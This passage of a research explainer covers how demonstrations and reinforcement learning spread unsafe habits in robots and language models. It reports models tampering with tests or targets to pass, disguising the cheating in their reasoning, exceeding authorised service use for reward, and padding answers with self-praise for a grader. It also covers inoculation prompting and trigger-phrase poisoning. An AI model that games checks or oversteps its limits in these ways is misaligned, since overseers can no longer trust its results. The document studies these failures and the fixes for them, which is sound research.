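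The paper doesn't explain the increase. The policy's own errors may have turned some careful attempts into damaging ones, as with the imprecise clone that passed cyclists too closely. The policy may also have averaged the demonstrations, since it predicts one central movement with some random variation around it. If the safe demonstrations went around a laptop and the unsafe ones went straight over it, the average route could still cross a corner of the laptop.

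### The test on a real arm

The researchers then tested two of the shelving and pouring policies on a real Franka Panda arm. One had learned from the recordings made without health bars, and the other from the full set with damaging recordings removed. A real arm has no health score, so they judged by eye whether it toppled something fragile or spilled water on the laptop. Each policy made ten attempts at each task.

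| Outcome in 20 attempts | Trained without health bars | Trained on filtered recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the task | 14 | 15 |
| Finished it safely | 1 | 13 |
| Behaved unsafely | 15 | 3 |

The paper describes this as a 60% reduction in unsafe behaviour, but the rate fell from 75% to 15%, which is a drop of 60 percentage points, or 80%. Twenty attempts are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The safer policy also finished the task as often as the other one, so it didn't become safer by doing less.

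The test can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of the health bars. One policy learned from a filtered set that included recordings operators made with the bars on screen, while the other learned only from recordings made without them. Many developers already have a large collection of ordinary recordings and can't add health bars to the sessions afterward. A useful test for them would compare policies trained on the ordinary recordings before and after filtering.

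### Putting damage in the reward

Balaji and colleagues also used the damage score in reinforcement learning. They subtracted it from the reward for the task:

$$r = R_{\text{task}} - w\,(d_{\text{mech}} + d_{\text{therm}} + d_{\text{fluid}})$$

Here $w$ sets how heavily damage is penalized. The policy that moved the cup of water received more reward as the cup got closer to its goal, plus 300 points on arrival. After 30,000 steps of reinforcement learning with the damage penalty, its rate of safe completion rose from 20% to 100%. Reinforcement learning removed a habit that imitation had made worse, because the reward included a direct measure of the harm.

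The gain on the shelving task was smaller, from 13% to 33%. For this task, the researchers left the imitation-trained policy unchanged and trained a second network to choose the random noise from which the policy generates its movements. This method picks among movements the policy can already produce, so it can't do much if few of them are safe. But the gain may also have been smaller because shelving is a harder task.

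A third experiment used no human demonstrations. The robot started with a plate in its gripper and had to place it on the counter below. When the reward depended only on the plate's distance from its target and on reaching it, the robot learned to drop the plate, since falling is the quickest way down. With no demonstrations to copy, it learned this shortcut from the reward. It almost never finished the task safely under this reward, but did so more than 80% of the time with the damage penalty.

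The researchers didn't test whether reinforcement learning on the task reward alone, after imitation, makes an operator's roughness worse. The reweighting formula suggests that this depends on the reward. The shelving reward was 1 for a shelved box and 0 otherwise, so gentle and rough successes earned the same reward. Roughness should then spread only if rough attempts succeed more often. The plate task's reward was also higher for getting closer sooner, which gives a rough method an advantage even if both methods always succeed.

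### Safe demonstrations and unsafe robots

General-purpose robot models also cause damage while completing tasks. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA, without any further training. It opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts, but only 4% of attempts succeeded without damage. For turning on a stove, the figures were 88% and 8%. This test counted any damage, which is stricter than requiring a health above 95.

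*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model trained only on safe demonstrations behaves much better. It used 200 simulated household tasks, each with a safety rule separate from its goal. In one group of tasks, for example, the robot must close a jar and carry it to a target. The rule is that the jar stays on the table until it is closed, and that the robot never tips or drops it. Software turns each rule into a small state machine, which checks the simulator at every step and records a violation as soon as the rule is broken. The state machine never stops the robot, so an attempt can succeed and still be unsafe.

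A computer program produced the 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each task. It planned the arm's movements from grasps that people had marked on 221 objects. The system also lets people record demonstrations by remote control. The software that later graded the trained robots checked every demonstration and discarded any that failed or broke the rule, so the contamination ratio was zero by that software's standard.

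They fine-tuned four VLAs on these demonstrations, training a separate copy of each for each of the six task groups, and ran more than 23,000 attempts. Before fine-tuning, the three models they could test almost never finished a task. Afterwards, the four models finished safely in 7.5% to 29.8% of attempts. Between 6% and 21% of their successes broke the safety rule.

Those percentages depend heavily on one group of tasks, called Clutter, in which the robot picks an object out of crowded tableware. No model ever broke the rule there, and most of the successes came from it. The counts that Peng and colleagues give for each group show how different the rest were:

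| Fine-tuned model | Successes that broke the rule | The same, without Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 6% | 20% (12 of 59) |
| π0 | 16% | 52% (30 of 58) |
| GR00T N1.6 | 21% | 76% (25 of 33) |
| SmolVLA | 21% | 92% (12 of 13) |

The models can't have copied these violations from the fine-tuning data, which had none. Lack of skill is a more likely cause. SmolVLA, the weakest of the four, typically broke the rule almost as soon as it touched something. π0 and π0.5 lasted longer. When they broke the rule while unstacking objects, they typically did so about a quarter of the way through the time remaining after first contact.

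More demonstrations of the same kind didn't always help. The researchers trained versions of π0.5 on 8, 20, 32 and 40 demonstrations per task. In Clutter, more data made the model finish more often. In the Cabinet tasks, where the robot has to open a drawer, put something inside and close it without knocking anything over, safe completions stayed close to zero. Peng and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need examples of near-failures and recoveries, which are scarce in a set of clean successes.

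### More violations from a safer robot

A robot that never moves breaks no rules. Before fine-tuning, the models avoided violations in 78% to 83% of attempts, largely because they often failed to touch anything relevant. Peng and colleagues therefore record when a robot first touches an object that matters to the task. From then on the robot is engaged, and only violations after that point count against it. The overall violation rate is then a product:

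$$P(\text{violation}) = P(\text{engaged}) \times P(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged})$$

| Model | Engaged | Violations once engaged | Violations in all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 before fine-tuning | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% |
| π0.5 after | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| π0 before fine-tuning | 56.3% | 29.6% | 16.7% |
| π0 after | 95.8% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA before fine-tuning | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% |
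| SmolVLA after | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

Fine-tuning made all three models engage far more often but break the rule less often once engaged. The overall risk of breaking the rule falls only if the second change outweighs the first. For π0.5, engagement doubled but the risk once engaged fell by more than half, so the overall risk fell. π0 engaged 1.7 times as often, while its risk once engaged fell by only a sixth. That risk would have had to drop to 17.4% to keep the overall risk unchanged. SmolVLA engaged 2.7 times as often, so its risk once engaged would have had to fall from 51.2% to 18.9% to keep its overall risk unchanged.

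Driving lessons can have the same effect. They make a new driver safer on each trip, but the driver then makes many more trips and so may have more accidents. π0 does not appear to have learned to break rules from the demonstrations, though someone who looked only at the totals might think so. The demonstrations included no unsafe examples to copy, and the risk once the robot was engaged fell, whereas a copied habit would normally raise it.

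Clutter tasks can distort the average risk once engaged, because a model that engages with more of them lowers its average without becoming safer at any task. Excluding Clutter, the risk once engaged fell from 61% to 29% for π0.5 and from 51% to 35% for π0, but only from 61% to 58% for SmolVLA. SmolVLA's extra violations therefore came almost entirely from engaging more often.

In two groups of tasks, SmolVLA became more likely to break the rule once engaged. When taking apart stacks, it broke the rule in 21 of 37 engaged attempts before fine-tuning and 64 of 82 after. When cleaning a container and pouring food into it, it did so in 3 of 24 before and 31 of 61 after. This still can't be copying, because the demonstrations for those tasks were also safe. A first touch may be too crude a measure of exposure. A robot that brushes against a stack and stops counts as engaged, and so does one that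 lifts several objects off it, but the second has many more chances to knock something over.

Violation rates in simulation are also a poor guide to real ones. Peng and colleagues ran three of the models on a physical arm in four settings that roughly matched simulated ones, giving 12 pairs of rates to compare. Simulated and real rates of safe success were strongly correlated (0.88), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). Part of this difference may be because people judged the violations on the real arm and the scenes were not exact matches.

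### Reinforcement learning beyond the demonstrations

*ExoStart* used human demonstrations as the starting point for reinforcement learning with no penalty for damage. Si and colleagues recorded 9 to 15 demonstrations with the glove for each of seven tasks, such as turning a key in a lock and opening an AirPods case. They used a planning program to convert the recordings into movements that were physically possible in a simulator. They then trained a policy in the simulator, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

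The demonstrations mainly gave the policy starting positions. It often began an attempt partway through a human's movement, which made success easier to reach. It hadn't first been trained to imitate the human's actions, and the reward didn't favour moving as the person had. Finally, the researchers ran the trained policy 250,000 times per task and used behaviour cloning to teach its actions to a second network, which worked from camera images and could control the real hand.

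In simulation, the first policy succeeded in 89% to 99% of attempts, depending on the task. But during development it sometimes departed from what the person had done, exploiting shortcuts in the tasks and moving its joints at high speed. The researchers responded with rules that end an attempt early, before the policy can earn the reward:

| Task | The attempt ends if |
|---|---|
| Turning a key, unscrewing a nut, flipping a cube | the palm tilts more than 30° from facing down |
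| Standing a box upright | the palm tilts more than 45° |
| Inserting a peg | the palm tilts more than 30°, or the peg turns while outside a 3 cm square around its first socket |
| Opening an AirPods case | the case starts to open while touching the surface below |

The rule for the AirPods case presumably stops the robot from prying the lid open against the surface instead of using its fingers. None of the listed rules directly limits joint speed. Si and colleagues don't report speeds with and without the rules, so it isn't clear how much the rules slowed the hand. The robot still departed from the demonstrations in some ways, such as unscrewing the nut with two fingers where the person had used three. That seems harmless, and the researchers point out that forcing the policy to match the person more closely could make it worse at the task.

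The seventh task, installing a light bulb, had no such rule. The simulator let solid objects sink into each other slightly, and the policy learned to push the bulb through the thin walls of the socket. It succeeded 98% of the time in simulation, but the second network installed the bulb only once in 50 attempts with the real hand. No person could have demonstrated this trick with a real socket. It might have arisen during reinforcement learning, or earlier, when the planning program fitted the recordings to a simulator. The second network then learned it from the first network's demonstrations.

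Reinforcement learning can also make a robot faster when speed isn't part of the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained real arms on tasks such as inserting a plug, rewarding only success. For the plug, they recorded a deliberately imperfect demonstration that took 99 steps. The first version of the policy to succeed in all 50 test attempts took 54 steps in the run they show.

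At least part of the incentive to hurry comes from discounting later rewards, here by a factor of 0.97 per step. At the start of the attempt, a success at step 99 is worth $0.97^{99} \approx 0.05$, and one at step 54 is worth about 0.19, nearly four times as much. Discounting had a similar effect on the self-play driving planner that squeezed through narrow gaps.

The arm may have become faster by cutting out pauses and detours rather than by moving more roughly, and the controller limits how far it can move in each step. But it could also have given up some of its safety margin. Early in training, an automatic system pulled the arm back whenever it strayed more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path, which kept a safe distance from obstacles. The system switched itself off after the robot completed an attempt with fewer than ten corrections. From then on, the reward didn't depend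 on keeping the demonstrator's distance from obstacles, unless a collision would have made the attempt fail.

Both robots in these experiments had force sensors, but Liu and colleagues don't compare how hard the arm pressed in the demonstrations with how hard it pressed after training. The π∗0.6 paper reports how many more jobs its robots finished per hour, which doesn't show whether they handled things more roughly. Balaji and colleagues track damage throughout reinforcement learning, but the reward always penalised damage in the runs that started from human demonstrations. None of these experiments shows whether force or contact gets worse when a robot that has learned from people is then rewarded only for finishing the task.

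Developers can limit force and speed directly, with a shield that blocks dangerous movements or a safety constraint during fine-tuning. They can also keep using the demonstrations while the robot practises. *IN-RIL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this to make training more stable, because reinforcement learning after imitation can suddenly ruin a working policy. It inserts one round of imitation after every few rounds of reinforcement learning, which raised success on a simulated transport task from 12% to 88%. The repeated imitation also pulls the robot back towards the way its operators handled objects, so it would tend to preserve their touch, whether gentle or heavy.

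## A coding experiment in which 1.2% of the examples cheated

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a shortcut occurred in the demonstrations, how often language models took it after imitation, and how often they did so after reinforcement learning that rewarded only passing a test. The robot-arm experiments did not make this comparison. The demonstrations came from another model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Nobody told it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of its examples cheated. After reinforcement learning, the worst-affected student model cheated on 96% of problems.

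### One puzzle and two scores

The puzzle is Countdown, which the earlier experiment on checking and backtracking also used. The player has to use each number exactly once. For example, the player can make 47 from 3, 5, 8 and 10 with 8 × 5 + 10 − 3.

In Countdown-Code, the puzzle comes as two short program files. The first contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the second contains a test that checks the answer. The model must return both files, so it can cheat by altering the test or the puzzle. The standard prompt doesn't forbid this, and it tells the model it will earn a reward only if the test passes.

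The proxy reward comes from running the returned test on the returned answer. The true reward comes from checking the answer against the original numbers and target, which the model can't change. An attempt counts as cheating if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one. Few training tasks allow cheating to be measured this exactly. Ordinary mathematics problems usually have no test to tamper with, and in real software it is hard to check whether a program does what its users need. In the main runs, Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward only to measure cheating, not to train the model.

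### How the usual filter kept the cheats

The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from o4-mini and, as is common practice, kept only those that passed the test, which left 15,599 examples. This filter removed honest failures but could not remove successful cheats. About 1.2% of the remaining examples, or roughly 190, were cheats.

The share of examples that cheated was probably higher than 1.2% on hard puzzles, and may have been much higher on the hardest ones. If o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, the filter discarded its honest attempt but would have kept a cheating one. A weaker student model is likely to get stuck on the same kind of puzzle.

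Training sets for real coding agents have a similar weakness. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined recorded runs that other developers had used to fine-tune an open coding agent, having kept each run because its code passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the submitted fixes alongside the reference fixes and had a language model review the differences. The model judged 6.9% of the submitted fixes to be wrong. Similar checks gave 5.4% for a second training set and 2.3% for a third. Some of these fixes were plainly shortcuts, such as one that made an exception for the exact case the test checked, but others may have been honest mistakes, so the figures are a rough upper limit on cheating. No person checked the model's judgments.

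Spot checks can easily miss cheats that are concentrated in a few tasks. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, a model reviewed 500 agent runs that had passed their tests and flagged 24 as reward hacking. All 24 came from 10 of the 89 tasks.

### Near zero after imitation, then 96%

Khalifa and colleagues tested eight Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained all eight with GRPO, without demonstrations, using the proxy reward plus a small reward for correct formatting. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

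The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on o4-mini's examples before the same reinforcement learning. These models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached 80 to 90% during training. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training. This supplies the comparison needed to attribute the cheating to the demonstrations:

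| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Cheating in the data | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All passing examples | 1.2% | Near zero | 96% |
| Cheats removed | 0% | Near zero | Near zero |
| No examples | None | No imitation stage | Did not learn to cheat |

The model learned to cheat occasionally from o4-mini, and reinforcement learning made the cheating about 80 times as frequent. The model cheats 96% of the time when it always gives its most probable answer, and 85% of the time when it samples its answers at random.

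Cheating in 1% of attempts is rare in a test but common enough to turn up regularly in training. Each training step used 32 puzzles with eight attempts at each, so a model that cheated 1% of the time would do so two or three times per step. The selection described earlier can then make cheating more common, because a cheat passes whether or not the puzzle is hard.

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B also solved fewer puzzles honestly as they learned to cheat, although their proxy reward was high. A developer who watched only that reward would have thought the training run was successful.

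A test straight after SFT is a poor guide to how a model will behave after reinforcement learning. A small sample can miss a rare habit, and even an accurate estimate wouldn't be enough to tell which models were at risk. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B both almost never cheated after SFT, but Llama's rate ended up near zero and Qwen's at 96%. A short trial of reinforcement learning on a task with an exact true score would be a more useful test. A hundred steps would have exposed the problem in Qwen2.5-7B, though the Qwen3 models changed more slowly.

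*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B and a version of o4-mini's demonstrations in which 10% cheated. Again the model cheated little after SFT alone, and reinforcement learning raised the rate above 96%, both with no KL penalty and with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. Under the reweighting formula, penalties that weak can't offset a large reward gap. The paper also notes that the KL penalty works word by word, and that a cheating answer can reuse most of the wording of an honest one. The result confirms that the rate can jump after SFT, but it can't show that the demonstrations were necessary, because this is one of the two models that had learned to cheat without any.

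### Is it the number of cheats or their share?

To test the effect of contamination, Khalifa and colleagues built datasets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on each dataset, then applied reinforcement learning.

| Model | Final cheating with 5% contamination | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | About 80% | About 80% |
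| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45–52% |

Models trained on a larger share of contaminated examples generally started cheating earlier. The share also affected the final level of cheating in the two Qwen models, but not in Llama. Increasing it from 5% to 10% made most of the difference, and increasing it from 10% to 20% had little further effect.

The result for Qwen2.5-3B is odd, because the same model reached a cheating rate of about 60% after reinforcement learning with no demonstrations. Demonstrations that included 5% cheats apparently made it less likely to cheat than it was without any. The other 95% showed it how to solve the puzzle honestly, which may have made cheating less worthwhile.

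Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). That team planted a hidden trigger in language models' training data, so that a particular phrase would make the models write gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When the team planted a trigger during fine-tuning instead, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

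The 2,000-example test can't show whether the share or the number of cheats matters, because raising the share from 5% to 20% in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number from 100 to 400. A comparison with the main experiment is more informative. There, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, and its cheating rate stayed below 20%. With only 100 cheats among 2,000 examples, the rate reached about 80%. Fewer cheats at a higher share led to more cheating, which supports the view that share matters. However, the smaller dataset also had far fewer honest examples, so the model may have been worse at the puzzle and had more to gain from cheating.

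Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their models needed a higher concentration because they are smaller. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Souly and colleagues got the same result with models of 600 million parameters. A better explanation may be that Souly and colleagues' poisoned examples contain a trigger phrase that the clean ones lack, so adding more clean text doesn't contradict them. In Countdown-Code, honest and cheating examples answer the same kind of prompt, so behaviour cloning reproduces the proportion of each.

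### The student copied the method of cheating

The demonstrations seem to have taught a particular way to cheat. o4-mini's cheats typically interfered with the test, and after SFT and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B did the same in nearly all its cheating attempts. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without demonstrations, instead changed the target to a number it could reach and never interfered with the test.

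This comparison is weak on its own because it involves two different models. Results from Damani and colleagues partly address that weakness. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on o4-mini's demonstrations, and after reinforcement learning it also interfered with the test. Their measure of cheating, which counts only that method, exceeded 96%. So the same model used one method after learning from o4-mini and another when it had found the shortcut itself.

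This could help investigators work out where a habit came from. If an agent cheats in the same unusual way as its demonstrations, it probably copied them. A different method would suggest that the agent found the shortcut during reinforcement learning.

### From the puzzle to ordinary programming

The researchers also gave three of the trained models HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. GPT-5-nano judged whether each program that passed the visible tests had cheated, which usually meant returning the expected answers without computing them. Its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

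| Model | Before training | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | Not stated | 0.17 |

Qwen3-8B was at 0.03 after SFT, so nearly all of its increase came from reinforcement learning. On harder problems from the programming site LeetCode, the three models ended lower, between 0.10 and 0.14. This is amplification in breadth, because the demonstrations covered only number puzzles. The models also switched from interfering with a test, as they had learned to do, to writing programs to fit one. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general willingness to exploit the reward, not just one trick.

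The new setting was still quite similar to the old one. It used the same two-file layout and the same promise of a reward for passing the test, so it says little about how the models would behave in an ordinary chat. The rate also covers only programs that passed the visible tests. It can therefore rise if a model writes fewer correct programs, even if it cheats no more often. (Whether such training spreads to general misconduct is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

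### Comparing the remedies

A remedy can stop a model from cheating by making it useless, so the true reward matters as much as the cheating rate. Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that cheated most. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but they had very different effects on honest work:

| Remedy | Cheating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cheats from the examples before SFT | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest of all |
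| Penalty for cheating in the reward | Below 20%, and lower with larger penalties | Recovered and kept rising |
| Prompt asking the model to leave the test alone | Fell quickly | About 40% |
| Stricter version of that prompt | Fell quickly | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none once the researchers removed the training prompt | Fell early, then partly recovered |

Removing the cheats worked best on both measures and had to be done only once, before training, but it requires a true score for every example. A penalty needs only a way to detect cheating during training. Detection is easy in Countdown-Code, because any cheat has to change something in the files that an honest answer leaves alone. It is harder in real software projects, where programmers also have good reasons to change tests. *The Verification Horizon* lists cases in which a reviewer would have to tell tampering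 from legitimate changes to when a test runs.

Larger penalties worked better because they made honest work the better choice at lower success rates. With a penalty of 0.25, a successful cheat still earned 0.75, while a failed honest attempt earned nothing, so honest work had the higher expected reward only if it succeeded more than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 0.75, that threshold fell to 25%. On HumanEval, increasing the penalty reduced the cheating rate from 0.38 to 0.15, which was still five times the rate before any training.

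Other experiments found that telling a model not to cheat isn't enough. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played games with deliberate loopholes, and some cheating remained even when the prompt forbade it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that such instructions delayed and reduced cheating during reinforcement learning but didn't prevent it. An instruction doesn't change which attempts earn the reward. In their written reasoning, the models often disguised what they were doing, and one described its cheating as a way of preventing cheating.

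Damani and colleagues tried a different reward on the same puzzle. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell o4-mini's demonstrations from the student's own answers. An answer that passed the test earned a reward in proportion to how much it looked like a demonstration. If 10% of the demonstrations cheated but 90% of the student's passing answers did, an ideal discriminator would give a cheating answer a 10% chance of being a demonstration and an honest answer a 90% chance, so the honest answer would earn nine times as much. With this reward, cheating rose briefly and then fell to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from about 20% to 60%. In theory, the pressure against cheating should ease once the student cheats no more often than its demonstrator. The researchers don't explain why the rate fell so far below 10%.

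### How inoculation prompting works

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed a counterintuitive remedy for fine-tuning on flawed examples. They add a request for the bad behaviour to each training prompt, then leave it out when people use the model. If the prompt already asks for a cheat, the model can predict one by following instructions, so training is less likely to change its default behaviour.

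In one test, they fine-tuned a Qwen model only on programs that passed a visible test by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. It had presumably learned the format and syntax from the examples without adopting cheating as its usual behaviour. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the effect didn't come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

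The wording of an inoculation prompt affects how well it works. In a test on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made an otherwise identical prompt much less effective. Prompts that made the untrained model misbehave more were generally better inoculation prompts, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, so developers can compare prompts before training. Inoculating clean data didn't significantly harm task performance, though in one case the model became worse at following instructions.

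Wichers and colleagues tested the method only with SFT. Khalifa and colleagues used it in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples. While the instruction was present, the model cheated on nearly every attempt. This probably explains why its true performance got worse, since a model that always cheats in training gets little practice at arithmetic.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already used the method on large models, in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview. The paper also cites work in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

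Inoculation hides the behaviour more than it removes it, since anyone who types the training instruction can bring it back. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned a Qwen model on programs that cheated on their tests. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model cheated on 96% of new problems. After inoculation with some clean examples mixed in, it cheated on 5%, but on 76% when the prompt contained the instruction or something close to it. They then replaced the instruction with a new token, an invented word that users can't type, and deleted the token after training. Given the same typed instructions, the model now cheated 30% of the time, about as often as the original model. The fix worked much less well on another model, Gemma, which still cheated 74% of the time when asked.

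Users may also trigger hidden behaviour by accident. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which harmless prompts, and even prompts with the opposite meaning, brought back broader misbehaviour. The strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt had produced. How often this happens varies. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), a replication on a different Qwen model found only three misaligned answers out of 721.

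### Small models and an open test file

Countdown-Code is a simple task, and anyone who compares the files can easily see the cheats. It doesn't cover an agent that works for hours and hides a shortcut among hundreds of legitimate changes. The result also depends on the model being able to change the test. Many developers keep their tests out of the model's reach, but they may still leave other shortcuts open, such as looking up an existing solution.

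The models had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Larger students cheated more in the main experiment, but it is unclear whether size itself made them more susceptible, because the researchers also trained them differently. They updated all the parameters of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, but used LoRA on the larger ones, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

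Results can also vary a lot from one run to the next. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten coding runs that differed only in their random seeds. The model ended up cheating in seven runs and stayed honest in one, and the other two runs collapsed. Khalifa and colleagues don't say how much their results varied between runs, so the near-zero rate for Llama 3.1 8B could be partly due to chance.

### Models that cheat without bad examples

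Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found much more cheating without seeded demonstrations. They used reinforcement learning on medium and hard LeetCode problems and gave the models write access to the test, but did not mention this access in the prompt. Afterwards, Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time, Llama 3.2 3B 79%, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B between 75% and 79%. Three of these four models had resisted cheating in Countdown-Code when they had no SFT.

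The difference may lie in how hard the problems were to solve honestly. From the first steps of training, Phi-4-mini and Llama tried to replace the test, but their early replacements failed. They then turned to honest solutions for a while, earned little reward, and went back to cheating with a method that worked. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still went back to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

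This fits the earlier reasoning that shortcuts spread most when a model can't do the job properly. In Countdown-Code, a model trained on clean examples solved 78% of the puzzles, so cheating could add little. On difficult tasks, clean demonstrations may protect much less against cheating.

Wu and Tang also compared remedies. One had a language model judge each attempt and penalise apparent cheating. Another penalised attempts when the model's internal activity resembled its response to sentences about taking shortcuts. For Phi-4-mini, the results were:

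| Reinforcement learning | Cheating when the test is writable | LeetCode problems solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Writable test, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Writable test, penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Writable test, penalty from internal activity | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Test closed to the model | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Closing the loophole during training did better than either penalty on both measures, and the model rarely cheated even when the researchers later opened the test.

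Better demonstrations of honest work might also help. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) compares agents trained on two different sets of examples before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the agents that started from about 13,600 narrow examples improved on their training tasks but got worse on other tasks, which is consistent with reward hacking. Those that started from about 78,000 varied examples improved on other tasks too. The second set was almost six times as large, so its size may explain some of the difference.

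Penalising violations seems to work better from the start of training than after a model has acquired the habit. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained a small Qwen model on tasks in which it could earn more by exceeding its authorised use of a service. Before training, the model broke the limit for extra reward in 12.5% of attempts. Reinforcement learning on the task alone raised this to 70.8%, while adding a penalty from the start reduced it to zero. When a model had already acquired the habit, further training with the penalty only partly removed it. Violations also appeared after training in tasks where the original model had shown none.

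Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a case outside programming in *OPD Before RL*. They trained models to answer science questions, and another model graded the answers against a checklist. A larger model, told to score as highly as possible, wrote the demonstrations. After SFT on these demonstrations and then reinforcement learning, the student model referred to the checklist or praised its own correctness in 75% of its responses. When the grader stopped giving credit for empty claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

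The alternative was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the larger model's word-by-word predictions. After the same reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of the responses made such claims, and the score hardly changed under stricter grading. Wang and colleagues suspect that the demonstrations contained some empty claims, which the student copied and reinforcement learning then amplified, but they didn't measure how many. They also ran SFT and reinforcement learning with demonstrations written without the instruction to maximise the score. The student then produced outlines of answers, and the grader gave it credit for content the outlines didn't contain.

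## Insecure code and small cheats that change wider behaviour

Public code is full of security holes, and a language model trained on it will reproduce some of them. More surprisingly, researchers reported in 2025 that some models fine-tuned only on insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. In the number-puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, by contrast, cheating spread only to other programming tasks.

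### Security holes copied from people

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it shouldn't. One common kind, SQL injection, occurs when a website puts a visitor's text directly into a database command. The page works for ordinary visitors, but someone who types part of a command may be able to read or delete other people's records.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 tasks in which security mattered. About 40% of the programs it wrote were vulnerable. The researchers had chosen situations where mistakes are easy to make, so the figure doesn't describe everyday programming. Asare and colleagues (2022) compared Copilot with human developers. They found places in real projects where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability and later fixed it, then asked Copilot to write the same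 code. It reproduced the flaw about a third of the time and the fix about a quarter of the time. Copilot made these mistakes less often than the people had, but only because the researchers had picked cases where the people always made them.

Later models still write vulnerable code. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) reports that 18.0% of GPT-4o's programs on one set of security-sensitive tasks contained a vulnerability, compared with 11.4% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Rates were much higher on a second set with more varied flaws, so these figures depend heavily on the tasks. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a study by Chong and colleagues in which automatic analysis found 11.2% more security issues in GPT-4o's solutions to LeetCode problems than in human ones, and 7.1% more on a set of algorithm tasks. GPT-4o often left out defensive checks.

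If GPT-4o had learned from code like those human solutions, this would be a case of imitation slightly amplifying a risky habit. But OpenAI hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't calculate the contamination ratio.

### Why functional tests leave the holes in place

In reinforcement learning for programming, the tests for a customer search might look up "Smith" and check that the right record comes back. A program with a security vulnerability can also pass this test. According to *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), such training mainly targets correct or efficient code, and security problems have persisted as models have become better programmers.

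Under the earlier formula for retraining on successes, a model's vulnerability rate stays the same if vulnerable and secure programs pass the tests equally often. Suppose instead that secure programs pass 76% of the time and vulnerable ones 80%, because a defensive check occasionally rejects an input that the tests expect the program to accept. A vulnerability rate of 18% would then rise to about 27% after ten rounds of retraining. The rate could also fall, since careless code may crash on an unusual test input.

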